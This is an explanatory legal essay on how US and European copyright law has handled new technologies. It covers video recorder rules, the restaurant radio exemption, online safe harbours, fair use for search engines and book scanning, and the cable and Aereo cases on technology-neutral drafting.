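In 1998 Congress wrote an even narrower rule for video, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Studios could add a signal to tapes to disrupt a recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts to the strength of the picture signal, so that copies came out badly distorted. This worked only if the recorder reacted to the signal, so Section 1201(k), printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1201* (2011), banned making or selling VHS recorders that did not, starting 18 months after the law passed. A second system, colorstripe, put distracting lines across the copy.

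Congress set sales thresholds for the rarer machines. Makers of Beta recorders had to comply only if people bought 1,000 of them in the United States in a single year. For 8mm recorders other than camcorders, the threshold was 20,000. Fourteen years after the Supreme Court ruled on the Betamax, Congress apparently considered Beta recorders too rare to regulate unless sales revived.

The drafters covered any other analogue cassette recorder that accepted the American television signal, so that a manufacturer could not escape the rule by inventing a new shape of cassette. They also gave "VHS format" and the other technical terms the meanings the industries understood in October 1998, which left little room for dispute. Professional machines and second-hand recorders were mostly exempt.

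The rule also limited the studios' use of these systems. They could block copies of pay-per-view programmes and of tapes they sold. On subscription channels they could block only copies made from a viewer's own copy, and they could not use the systems on ordinary free broadcasts at all. Viewers could therefore still time-shift, which the Court had found fair in 1984.

Section 1201(k) covered only the machines it was written for, analogue video recorders that used magnetic tape, and people later stopped buying them. In 1999, before the duty took effect, companies began selling recorders that stored television programmes digitally on a hard disk. The last major manufacturer of VHS recorders stopped making them in 2016. Congress has had no reason to amend the rule, since it now applies to hardly anyone. For digital video, copyright owners rely on other parts of section 1201, which forbid people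 to bypass copy protection and do not name formats. The narrow rule suited a short-lived problem that the studios and the manufacturers both understood.

### The radio in the restaurant

Playing a radio to customers is a public performance of the songs, even though the station has already paid to broadcast them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that George Aiken, who owned a small fast-food restaurant, owed nothing for playing a radio through four ceiling speakers. In the 1976 act Congress wrote an exemption based on his case. A business could play broadcasts on "a single receiving apparatus of a kind commonly used in private homes", as long as it did not charge people to listen or transmit the broadcast further.

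The exemption was meant to spare businesses too small to subscribe to a commercial background-music service. It used home equipment as a proxy for smallness. As household stereos improved, the exemption covered the improved ones without an amendment or a rate-setting tribunal.

The drawback was that a shop's lawyers could not tell from the wording whether the exemption covered speakers in the ceiling, or how far speakers could be from the receiver. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later examined the exemption after a complaint from the European Union's predecessor. The panel's report, *United States* (2000), lists eight factors that American judges had considered, including floor area, the number of speakers, noise levels and whether a business with similar revenue would normally pay for background music.

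The proxy could also exempt large businesses. In *Broadcast Music Inc v. Claire's Boutiques Inc* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a chain of more than 700 shops to rely on the exemption. The Eighth Circuit did the same for another chain in *Edison Brothers Stores, Inc. v. Broadcast Music, Inc* (1992). Both courts ruled this way because they looked at the equipment in each branch and ignored the size of the company.

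Even so, the phrase's meaning drifted only modestly. The US government told the WTO panel that only three judgments since 1976 had allowed a defendant to use the exemption. The European side said that no restaurant or bar larger than 1,500 square feet had ever qualified. Judges could compare each new case with Aiken's restaurant, which was 1,055 square feet, and that kept the phrase's meaning from expanding as fast as home equipment did.

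In 1998 Congress replaced the home-equipment test for ordinary songs with numerical limits. A shop of less than 2,000 square feet, or a restaurant or bar of less than 3,750, can play radio and television music free on any equipment. A larger business can do so if it uses no more than six loudspeakers, with at most four in one room. It can have up to four televisions, at most one per room, with screens no larger than 55 inches. The home-equipment test remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 110*, but both sides in the WTO case agreed that for music it now covers only dramatic works such as operas.

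An owner can answer most of these questions by measuring the floor. One estimate put more than 520,000 shops, restaurants and bars below the floor limits, so this is the kind of frequent, similar decision for which Kaplow recommends a rule. The problem was where Congress set the limits. The panel's figures, which come from two studies using the same business database, show how far they had moved from the size of Aiken's restaurant.

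| Type of business | No larger than Aiken's restaurant (1995 study) | Below the 1998 floor limits (1999 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 16% | 70% |
| Bars | 13.5% | 73% |
| Shops | 18% | 45% |

International copyright rules allow exceptions only in "certain special cases", which the panel took to mean clearly defined and narrow. Nobody disputed that the 1998 numbers were clear, but they failed because they exempted most restaurants and bars. The United States argued that many of these businesses played no music or played only compact discs, but the panel counted every business that could use the exemption. The home-equipment test passed because the courts had applied it narrowly and the panel thought the phrase was clear enough without technical specifications, though it agreed in principle that the equipment found in homes changes over time.

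The numbers have since become outdated in a way the old phrase would not have. A 55-inch television was a luxury in 1998 and is now ordinary in a living room. A large sports bar with a 65-inch screen cannot use the exemption for music played on that screen. Congress also limited the exemption to broadcasts from licensed radio and television stations and programmes from cable or satellite companies, so it does not cover a café of any size that plays an online streaming service.

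Congress has not changed the provision, although the United States lost the case. In 2001 arbitrators put the annual loss to European copyright owners at about €1.2 million, too little to make the matter urgent in Washington. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records the EU thanking the United States for its latest status report, addendum number 247, and asking again for a quick solution.

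### Safe harbours for online services

The same 1998 act that dealt with video recorders also protected internet companies from liability for what their users copy. Tang (2021), in *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep*, recounts that senators feared crippling lawsuits against companies that could not avoid handling infringing material in the ordinary course of business. ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music, had proposed that these companies buy licences instead, but Congress rejected the idea.

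Congress defined the four safe harbours in Section 512 by what a company does: transmitting data for users, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, storing material at a user's direction, or linking to material elsewhere. A company that stores users' files must not knowingly leave infringing files up, and must quickly remove a file after a proper notice from the copyright owner. All four safe harbours also require a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Congress mixed exact requirements, such as the contents of a notice, with looser terms such as "expeditiously".

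The storage provision has held up well. Congress did not limit it to particular kinds of files or websites, so YouTube, which opened in 2005, could rely on the same words as the web hosts of 1998. In a lawsuit the media company Viacom brought against YouTube, a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the protection covered converting users' videos into a standard format and playing them back.

File sharing exposed the drafters' assumptions about where files would be. Section 512 lets a copyright owner identify an infringer quickly, without a lawsuit or a judge's prior approval. The owner files a notice with a court clerk, who must issue a subpoena ordering the service provider to name the customer. In July 2002 the RIAA used this process to demand the name of a Verizon customer who was offering about 800 songs through KaZaA, a program that let people search one another's computers directly.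 Verizon refused, and a trial judge ordered it to comply.

In December 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington reversed that order. Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2003), in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc*, who was no relation to the Supreme Court justice, pointed out that a valid notice must identify material for the provider to remove or block. The songs were on the customer's own computer, so Verizon had nothing to remove. The RIAA had three answers:

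- Verizon could block access to the songs by closing the customer's account. Ginsburg replied that elsewhere in section 512 Congress had treated blocking material and closing an account as different remedies.
- A notice only has to include "substantially" the required information. The committee reports showed that Congress had in mind slips such as a misspelt name, and this notice identified nothing that Verizon could take down.
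- The act defines "service provider" broadly enough to include Verizon. Ginsburg said that this argument "borders upon the silly", because the definition did not remove the need for a valid notice.

Congress had required takedown notices for the three safe harbours that involve storage, but not for the one that covers transmission. Ginsburg found no sign that anyone in Congress had imagined users exchanging files directly. He sympathised with the record companies but held that judges could not rewrite the act to fit an internet architecture its drafters had not foreseen.

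Napster opened less than a year after Congress passed the act, so this part of it was out of date almost at once. Congressional committees held hearings on file sharing while the judges considered the case, but Congress did not extend the subpoena. From 2004 the record companies sued unnamed defendants in bulk and asked judges for subpoenas in those lawsuits, which was slower and cost more. The safe harbour for transmission worked as Congress intended, because it protected companies that only carried data. The copyright owners' half of the bargain failed because it depended on infringing files being on a company's server.

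The *Cox* ruling has also weakened the safe harbours. Cox could not use one, because courts had found it had no reasonable policy on repeat infringers. The record companies argued that the safe harbours would have no effect if providers were not liable without them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the majority replied that a safe harbour is only a defence and does not create liability. Justice Sotomayor thought the decision upset the balance Congress had struck in 1998.

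Companies that store users' files may have more reason than internet providers to keep meeting the conditions, because the copies are on their own servers and copyright owners can accuse them of infringing directly. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress watch whether internet providers drop their policies on repeat infringers. If they do, Congress could strengthen the incentives or make some of the conditions compulsory.

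## Why could fair use absorb search engines and book scanning, and at what cost?

A search company has to copy web pages before anyone can search them. Congress had defined copies so broadly in 1976 that nearly all of this copying was infringement unless an exception applied. The safe harbours of 1998 covered only some of it, and the rest depended on fair use. The companies mostly won because judges had begun to ask what a copy was for. On a plain reading of the four fair use factors, they had looked likely to lose, since they were commercial and copied creative works whole.

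### What a copy is for

The Association of Research Libraries traces the idea of "transformative use" to Pierre Leval, a federal judge who coined the phrase in a 1990 law review article. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1994, in a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Under the first factor, judges now ask whether the new work merely takes the place of the original or adds something "with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the use, the less the other factors count. Congress has never put the word "transformative" in section 107.

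The first image search engines changed only the size of a picture, while a parodist changes the song itself, so it was not obvious that the idea of transformative use applied to them. In January 1999, Arriba Soft copied 35 pictures from the web by Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West. Its program downloaded each picture at full size, made a small, low-resolution version called a thumbnail, and deleted the large copy. Kelly argued that Arriba had reproduced his images exactly and added nothing to them.

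In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that Arriba's thumbnails of Kelly's photographs were fair use. Judge Nelson found the thumbnails transformative because Kelly took his pictures for people to look at, while Arriba used the thumbnails to help people find pictures. She agreed that moving a work to a new medium does not transform it, since someone who turns a CD into MP3 files still listens to the music. The thumbnails did not harm Kelly's market because they blurred when enlarged, so anyone who wanted a good copy still had to go to his site. Arriba had to copy whole images because people would struggle to recognise part of one. Only the creative nature of the photographs weighed slightly in Kelly's favour.

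The judges left open whether Arriba could also display his full-size pictures inside its own page. They had ruled in 2002 that it could not (Congressional Research Service, *"Fair Use" on the Internet*), but they withdrew that opinion because neither side had properly raised the question.

The facts were less favorable to the search engine in the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007). Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models by subscription and had licensed another company to sell small versions for mobile phones. Other websites republished its pictures without permission, and Google's image search showed thumbnails of them. A thumbnail could therefore replace something that Perfect 10 sold. Google also shared advertising revenue with some of the offending websites. The trial judge ruled that the thumbnails were not fair use.

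Judge Ikuta and her colleagues reversed that ruling. She wrote that a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and that this may be more transformative than a parody, which usually entertains people as the original does. The trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm was hypothetical. Ikuta also quoted the House committee's old refusal to freeze fair use while technology was changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines* described the appeals ruling as an expansion of *Kelly*. The expansion was considerable, because Kelly had no market for small pictures and Perfect 10 did.

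For the full-size pictures, the court relied on the statute's definitions instead of fair use. Displaying a work means showing a copy of it, and a copy is a material object. Google stored no full-size pictures. It sent the user's browser an address, and the browser fetched the picture from the website that held it. Google therefore displayed no copy, even if its page made people think it did. The answer depended on whose computer held the file, as it had when the record companies tried to get a customer's name from Verizon.

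### Silence as permission

Google also stored a copy of each web page, which people could open through a "Cached" link in the search results. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, saw a chance to sue over this. Over three days in January 2004 he wrote 51 works and put them on a website where anyone could read them free. He set the site to let search engines index it. He knew that a short piece of code, the "no-archive" tag, would stop Google from offering cached copies, and he left it out. He then sued Google for $2.55 million, or $50,000 a work.

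In *Field v. Google* (2006), Judge Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that Field had set out to manufacture a claim, and ruled for Google on every ground it had raised. He held that the cached pages were fair use because people used them for things the originals could not do, such as reading a page that was offline or seeing how it had changed. He also held that Field had given Google a licence by saying nothing.

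That second holding reverses the usual arrangement, in which the person who wants to copy has to ask. Jones had practical reasons for it, since Google could not contact the owners of billions of pages, while an owner could add the tag in seconds, and the industry had long treated such signals as standard. According to Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008), another court followed him two years later when it dismissed most of a second challenge to caching. But Field was an unusually weak plaintiff for such an important question because he knew exactly how the tag worked. His conduct is little guide to what it means when a website owner who has never heard of the tag doesn't use it.

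### Ten million books without text

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries, including Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, and let each library download scans of its own books. In 2008 thirteen universities announced a shared collection of these files, HathiTrust, which grew to 80 institutions and more than ten million works. A group of authors and their associations sued in 2011.

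In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the plaintiffs argued that fair use was not available because Congress had already decided, in section 108, what libraries may copy. Judge Parker disagreed because section 108 does not affect fair use. The photocopying rule therefore did not block a use its drafters had not imagined.

HathiTrust let anyone search its books, but the results showed only page numbers and the number of times a term appeared. Parker held that this was fair use:

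- **Purpose.** Authors write books for people to read, and there was no evidence that they wrote them for text searches. The search served a new purpose.
- **Nature of the works.** This counted for little once the use was transformative.
- **Amount.** A search is reliable only if it covers the whole book. The libraries kept four copies of each file, on two servers and two backup tapes, and Parker accepted that they needed all four.
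- **Market.** Only harm from substitution counts. A hostile review can ruin a book's sales without infringing its copyright, and nobody reads a list of page numbers in place of the book.

The authors replied that libraries might one day have paid for licences to search. Parker refused to count that loss, although the same appeals court had counted lost licence fees against Texaco twenty years earlier. The two rulings are consistent only if a judge first decides whether the use is transformative, and considers lost fees, which may then decide the case, only when it isn't. This approach avoids the circular argument that troubled Judge Jacobs in *Texaco*, but it makes the outcome depend mostly on the word "transformative", which is not in the statute.

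HathiTrust also gave the full text to people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. The trial judge had called this transformative, but Parker disagreed, because blind readers read a book for the same reasons as everyone else. He still found it fair, since a congressional committee had used copies for blind people as an example of fair use and publishers rarely sold books in accessible formats. In *Google Books Round 86* (The Laboratorium, 2014), a law professor wrote that the judges did not seem to find the case hard.

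### Twenty million books with snippets

Google's own service was a harder case because it showed people some of the text. The Authors Guild and several writers sued in September 2005. Three years later the two sides announced a settlement. Google would pay $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and could sell access to out-of-print books and share the revenue with their owners. Owners who did nothing would be included. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal on 22 March 2011 as unfair to the many owners who had taken no part in negotiating it, and thought such questions were for Congress. The lawsuit then continued over the much smaller service that Google was running.

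By 2015 Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. A search displayed short extracts, or *snippets*, which Google had limited in several ways:

- A snippet was an eighth of a page, about three lines in an ordinary book.
- A search term produced at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page. Everyone who entered the term saw the same ones.
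- Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that anyone wanted.
- Owners could have a book removed from snippet view by filling in an online form.

The authors' lawyers had researchers search the plaintiffs' books for weeks. They never recovered as much as 16 percent of a book, and what they found was in scattered pieces.

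Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). On the first factor, he thought the snippets made the search more useful. In his example, a researcher who finds 39 mentions of Einstein in a book can skip it if a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat. Google ran no advertising on the service, though it profited indirectly from attracting people to its search engine. Leval gave this profit little weight, because reviewers, historians and newspapers work for money too. The Supreme Court had suggested in *Sony* that commercial uses are presumptively unfair, which he called "enormously overstated".

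He thought the second factor made no difference. On the third, the "portion used", he looked mainly at how much the public could see instead of how much Google had copied. That reading made it possible to approve the copying of entire libraries.

On the fourth factor, market harm, Leval accepted that Google would cost authors some sales. A student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find it in a snippet and never buy or borrow the biography. But copyright does not protect a date, and Leval required a significant effect, which scattered fragments could not have. He took seriously the authors' argument that hackers might steal the scans, but found no evidence that anyone had stolen a file.

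Leval approved the service only "as presently designed", and noted that showing a continuous 16 percent of a book would raise a very different question. A competitor can therefore be fairly confident if it copies Google's settings, but not if it wants to show half a page. The precedent turned part of the fair use standard into a rule based on numbers Google's engineers had chosen.

The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that a "singular focus on transformative use" had overridden the factors in the statute. The justices declined in April 2016. Other judges had similar doubts, because the statute gives authors control over derivative works, such as films and translations, and defines them to include any form in which a work is "transformed." The federal appeals court in Chicago preferred to ask whether the copy complements the original, as a nail does a hammer.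 Leval answered that a film presents the novel's expression again in another form, while a search provides information about the book. The Association of Research Libraries, which represents the kind of library that supplied the books, thought his opinion had put to rest the complaint that judges had strayed from his original idea. The opinion settled what Leval meant, but not whether Congress would have agreed.

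### Lending the whole book

The Internet Archive, a non-profit best known for preserving old web pages, scanned books as Google did but let people read them in full. From 2011 it lent each scan to only as many people at a time as it had printed copies in storage, and compared this to ordinary library lending. In 2018 it began counting partner libraries' copies toward this limit. It eventually offered 3.2 million copyrighted books and made about 70,000 loans a day. When the pandemic closed schools and libraries in March 2020, it raised the limit to 10,000 simultaneous readers of each book. Four publishers sued on 1 June over 127 titles, and the Archive restored its usual limits two weeks later.

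The Internet Archive claimed that its lending was transformative because it was more convenient and gave the public better access to books, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Book Publishers Defeat Internet Archive Appeal Over Digital Scanning* (2024). In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), Judge Robinson and two Second Circuit colleagues unanimously rejected this argument. People read the scans for the same reason they would read the books, and the publishers already licensed e-books to libraries. The Archive had advertised its scheme to libraries by saying "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" MediaPost's *Internet Archive's E-Book Lending Infringes Copyright, Appeals Court Says* quotes Robinson's fear of "widescale copying that deprives creators of compensation". Unlike the trial judge, the appeals judges accepted that the lending was noncommercial, but this did not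 change the result. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* describes the prospects for large-scale digital lending as "bleak".

The libraries had a real grievance. They can lend a printed book until it falls apart, but some publishers' e-book licences expire after two years or 26 loans and often cost more than the printed book. As in the medical libraries' case, the judges had no power to set a reasonable fee.

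The results differed because of what the reader could see. Google and the Archive both copied millions of whole books, so a rule against copying whole works would have stopped both, and a rule permitting libraries to scan would have allowed both. Judges could separate them by asking what the copies were for and whether they substituted for the originals. The blind readers' case shows that this test still requires judgment, since those copies also served the books' original purpose, but hardly any publisher was selling to blind readers.

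### Europe's closed list

Judges in the European Union had no general standard like fair use. A 2001 directive lists about twenty exceptions, each for a stated purpose such as quotation or teaching, and member states cannot add others.

In Germany an artist sued Google over thumbnails of pictures from her website. In April 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that no exception covered them, including the one for quotation. Google still won, because the court found that the artist had consented to the thumbnails by putting her pictures on the open web without blocking search engines, which is close to what Jones had decided in Nevada. In 2017 the same court considered photographs that customers had copied from a paid website onto free ones, much as in *Perfect 10*. It ruled for the search engine again, this time because nobody could expect its operator to check the legality of every picture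 first.

Google could not rely on consent for book scanning, because a publisher cannot put a no-archive tag in a printed book. In December 2009 a Paris court ruled against Google in a suit by La Martinière, the owner of the publishing house Éditions du Seuil. Google argued that its snippets were short quotations, but the judges said it had selected them at random, so they did not inform readers as the exception for short quotations required. That randomness later helped Google in New York, because it made the snippets a poor substitute for the book. The Paris court awarded €300,000 in damages and set a penalty of €10,000 for each day that Google continued. The companies settled in 2011.

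The French parliament then tried to solve the problem with a 2012 law that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless their authors objected within six months. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the law conflicted with the existing copyright directive, because France did not ensure that each author heard about the scheme. The EU permitted this kind of licensing only in 2019, in a directive that also created exceptions for text and data mining.

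The Danish company Infopaq ran into the same list on a smaller scale. It scanned newspapers, searched them for clients' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that even eleven words, fewer than in Google's three-line snippets, could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Infopaq relied on the exception for temporary copies, but it did not cover the printouts, which last until somebody throws them away.

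Under the closed list, French publishers got an answer about three and a half years after they sued, much sooner than American authors did. But the list did not always make the law clearer. German judges had to infer consent from the conduct of an artist who was suing to stop the copying, and Infopaq's dispute, which began in 2005, was back before the Court of Justice in 2012.

### The price of waiting

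The longest American wait was over software. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to write for Android, its phone operating system. It copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, the labels programmers use to call up ready-made functions, and wrote its own code to perform them. Oracle bought the company behind Java in 2010, sued Google that August and eventually sought nearly $9 billion. A judge ruled for Google in 2012 and a jury did so in 2016, but an appeals court reversed both results. In April 2021 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to two that the copying was fair use. Justice Breyer assumed that copyright protected the code but declined to decide whether it did, so after more than ten years programmers still did not know whether anyone can own such labels. He reasoned that technology was changing fast and the Court should answer no more than it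 had to.

| Dispute | Technology arrived | Years in court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library photocopying | 1959 (first plain-paper office copier) | 1968–1975 (7) | Fair use, after a tied Supreme Court vote |
| Home taping | 1975 (Betamax) | 1976–1984 (7) | Taping to watch later was fair use, and Sony was not liable |
| Google Books | 2004 (library scanning) | 2005–2016 (10½) | Fair use |
| *Google v. Oracle* | 2008 (first Android phone) | 2010–2021 (10½) | Fair use |
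| Internet Archive lending | 2011 (scanned loans) | 2020–2024 (4) | Not fair use |

The federal government and Sony each won one of the four longest cases, and Google won the other two. All three could pay lawyers for years and carry on in the meantime, so the medical libraries kept copying and Google kept scanning. By the time the last judges ruled, many people relied on what the defendants had built. Breyer counted the harm that stopping Google would do to the public as a reason to rule in its favour. A company that had given up early could not have used that argument.

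The risk of losing is as great a burden as the legal bills. A defendant has to prove fair use, usually after making the copies. If the defense fails, an owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for it. A company that had unlawfully scanned a million such books would owe at least $750 million. Google could take that risk, but few start-ups or libraries could.

Jim Bouton, Betty Miles and Joseph Goulden, the three writers who took the Google case to the end, also waited ten years and received nothing, though the rejected settlement would have paid them. Readers got less than the settlement offered because no judge could order Google to open its scans and pay for them.

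Neither the courts nor Congress has settled how *orphan works*, out-of-print books whose owners cannot be found, can be used. In 2011 the University of Michigan planned to lend digital copies of such books. After authors sued, it suspended the plan because it feared its checks were letting in books still on sale. The judges declined to rule on a project that had not started. Congress had considered orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither, so people who find an orphan work through Google Books generally still see three lines at a time.

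## Can a technology-neutral rule still be outmanoeuvred?

Google needed fair use because it had plainly made copies. A company needs no defence if it arranges its equipment so that it never does anything the statute reserves to the copyright owner. Companies that deliver television have tried this several times with the right to perform a work in public. The word "perform" names no device, so it is technology-neutral. Cable operators still fell outside the right for years, and a remote video recorder later did too.

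### The antenna on the hill

In 1960 Fortnightly sold cable television in Clarksburg and Fairmont, two West Virginia cities where hills blocked most signals. It put antennas on the hills, picked up five stations 52 to 82 miles away, and sent their programmes by cable to about 13,000 of the area's 20,500 households for $3.75 to $5 a month. United Artists had licensed films to the five stations, and some of the licences expressly forbade cable systems to carry them. Fortnightly had no licence, and United Artists sued.

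In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), Justice Stewart accepted that Congress had not imagined cable television when it passed the 1909 Copyright Act. He said the Court had to read the Act in the light of "drastic technological change". Earlier judges had done this for radio by treating the station as the performer and the listeners as its audience. Stewart summarized their rulings as "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." The case then depended on whether a cable company was more like a broadcaster or a viewer.

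The appeals court had asked how much Fortnightly did to bring the programme to the viewer. Stewart rejected that test because the manufacturer of a television set also does a great deal. He asked instead what function the equipment served. He reasoned that a household that put its own antenna on a hill and ran a wire home would not be performing the programme, and that Fortnightly's system differed only in that a business owned the antenna. Fortnightly won by five votes to one, with three justices taking no part.

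Justice Fortas, dissenting, compared the Court's task to "trying to repair a television set with a mallet". He thought the test of function was too vague to guide anyone. A television camera in a theatre serves the same function as a spectator's eye, but nobody would say the company filming the play was merely watching it. He preferred to follow a 1931 ruling that a hotel performed music when it piped a radio broadcast into its rooms.

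Six years later the networks brought a harder case. One cable system imported signals from more than 450 miles away, which no household antenna could have received because of the curvature of the earth. Another, in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although 113 others were at least as close. The appeals court tried to separate local signals from distant ones, but in the Supreme Court's *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), Stewart refused to draw that line. He held that relaying a broadcast was a viewer's function at any distance, and that an operator who chose a station had not chosen its programmes. The copyright owners argued that imported programmes spoiled the market for reruns. Stewart replied that advertisers pay for audiences wherever they live, and that any remaining problem was for Congress to solve. The following year the Court relied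 on the two cable rulings when it decided that George Aiken's restaurant owed nothing for playing the radio.

The Court had ignored the machinery and compared functions, as advocates of neutral law often recommend. But the result of such a comparison depends on how the technology is first described. Once Stewart had described cable as a better antenna, neither the distance nor the choice of stations could change the answer.

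### A broad right and a narrow licence

Congress could have settled the matter before either ruling. A 1967 House bill contained a detailed provision that would have exempted some cable systems, made others fully liable and put the rest in between. House members removed it on the floor because another committee had jurisdiction over communications. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, initially asked the justices to wait for Congress. By 1974 the latest bill was still in a Senate subcommittee.

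When Congress finally updated the law in 1976, it drafted the right and the exception in opposite styles, making the right very broad. Anyone who shows the images of a film or programme, or makes its sounds audible, now performs it, so viewers perform too, though privately when at home. A performance is public if someone transmits it to the public "by means of any device or process", whether people receive it together or separately, "at the same time or at different times". This wording, the *transmit clause*, covers cable without naming it.

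The exception, Section 111, is a compulsory licence that lets cable systems relay broadcasts without the copyright owners' permission. The operator must file the required statements and pay a fee based on its revenue and the number of distant stations it carries. Because Congress defined "cable system" in some detail, a company with a new way of relaying television could be covered by the right without qualifying for the licence.

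### A recorder at the cable company

In March 2006 the cable operator Cablevision announced a video recorder that would run on its own computers instead of in customers' homes. When a customer pressed a button on the remote control, Cablevision's computers saved the programme to a part of a hard disk reserved for that customer, then played it back through the cable on request. Film studios and television networks sued. They alleged only that Cablevision itself infringed copyright, not that it contributed to infringement by its customers, and Cablevision gave up any fair use defence. These choices removed the most flexible parts of copyright law from the case.

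Judge Denny Chin, who later rejected the Google Books settlement, ruled against Cablevision on three grounds. In the Second Circuit's *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the appeals court reversed him on all of them:

- **Buffering.** The system held every channel briefly in memory, for no more than 1.2 seconds at a time, in case a customer wanted to record it. The statute requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration", and this did not.
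- **Recording.** The customer made the stored copy. Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008) reports that the judges compared Cablevision to a shopkeeper who charges people to use a photocopier.
- **Playback.** Cablevision made a separate copy for each customer and played it only to that customer. Only one household could receive each transmission, so none was "to the public".

If a thousand customers recorded the same episode, Cablevision stored a thousand copies, and under the playback ruling it gave no public performances. If it had saved disk space by keeping one copy for everybody, it might well have infringed.

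The result was sensible, since people could already do the same thing with a recorder under the television. Goldman, in *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, welcomed the end of an odd distinction between a recorder that people own and one they use as a service, though he noted that the court had to get past a lot of contrary precedent. But the court's reasoning added a technical test to a technology-neutral clause. An engineer could now learn from the opinion that a service could avoid a public performance by keeping a separate copy for each viewer.

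### Thousands of tiny antennas

Aereo, which opened in New York in 2012, built its service around that test. It let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee, and it paid the broadcasters nothing. Its warehouse held thousands of antennas, each the size of a dime. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that person alone and tuned it to the station. The system converted the signal for the internet, saved it in the subscriber's own folder, and began streaming from that folder a few seconds later. Two neighbours watching the same match each had a separate antenna, copy and stream.

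Aereo could have served everyone with one antenna and one copy, but it duplicated both to satisfy the law. Like Grokster, it designed its system to fit a precedent. A divided Second Circuit panel applied *Cartoon Network* and let the service continue. Chin, now an appeals judge, dissented and called the system "a Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* records that the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 25 June 2014. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes both opinions. Justice Breyer first asked whether Aereo performed at all or merely supplied equipment. He found the text unclear, so he turned to history. Congress had rewritten the definition in 1976 largely to overturn *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*, and Aereo was doing nearly what those cable companies had done. One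 difference was that cable sent every channel constantly, while Aereo's machines did nothing until somebody clicked. Breyer thought this could not matter, because neither the viewer nor the broadcaster would notice the difference.

He then held that the performances were public, because one can transmit something through many separate acts, just as a person can send friends the same message in one email or in several. Otherwise, he reasoned, people could never receive a performance "at different times", as the clause allows. He added that if Aereo were right, any cable company could escape the law by switching to tiny antennas. He did not decide how the law applies to remote recorders and online storage, but noted that people who store works they already own are not "the public" in the same sense.

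Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought Aereo did not perform the programmes, because its subscribers chose them. Lower courts had held a company directly liable only if it chose to do something to the particular work, which lawyers call *volitional conduct*. Netflix performs films because it selects the ones it offers, but a copy shop does not choose what its customers copy. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He thought the majority had replaced a clear rule with a test of whether a service "looks-like-cable-TV", and had given no criteria for it. If the test covered only live television, Aereo could escape again by making subscribers wait until a programme had ended. He agreed that the service ought not to be allowed, but noted that the broadcasters had other claims still to be heard, including for contributory infringement.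 If those failed, he thought Congress should close the loophole.

Breyer's argument about "different times" is the better part of his opinion, since it relies on the statute's words and would have been a direct answer to *Cartoon Network*. His comparison with cable is weaker because it gives little guidance on the next service. Still, the confusion Scalia feared has been limited. In 2017 two federal appeals courts held that the volitional-conduct test had survived *Aereo*, which they treated mainly as a ruling about services like cable.

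Aereo, held liable because it resembled a cable system, next asked to be treated as one so that it could pay the statutory licence fee and keep operating. The Copyright Office refused, because it took section 111 to cover local cable systems, not retransmission over the internet. That October a trial judge also rejected the argument, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November.

### Four problems with neutrality

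In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Brad Greenberg argues that technology-neutral drafting is often self-defeating and identifies four problems with it. The Aereo litigation is one of his main examples. In *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, Linford (2016) accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts his solution.

Greenberg's first objection to technology-neutral rules is that legislators who extend a right to all future devices cannot predict the effects. The Betamax is good evidence for this. It came within one vote of losing in the Supreme Court, but the studios that had tried to stop it later earned a large part of their income from selling films on cassette. Linford replies that Greenberg's alternative ties the law to familiar machines. Greenberg would protect the use of works in listed kinds of technology, and one of his examples, devices for recording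 films and programmes, would have covered the Betamax from the start.

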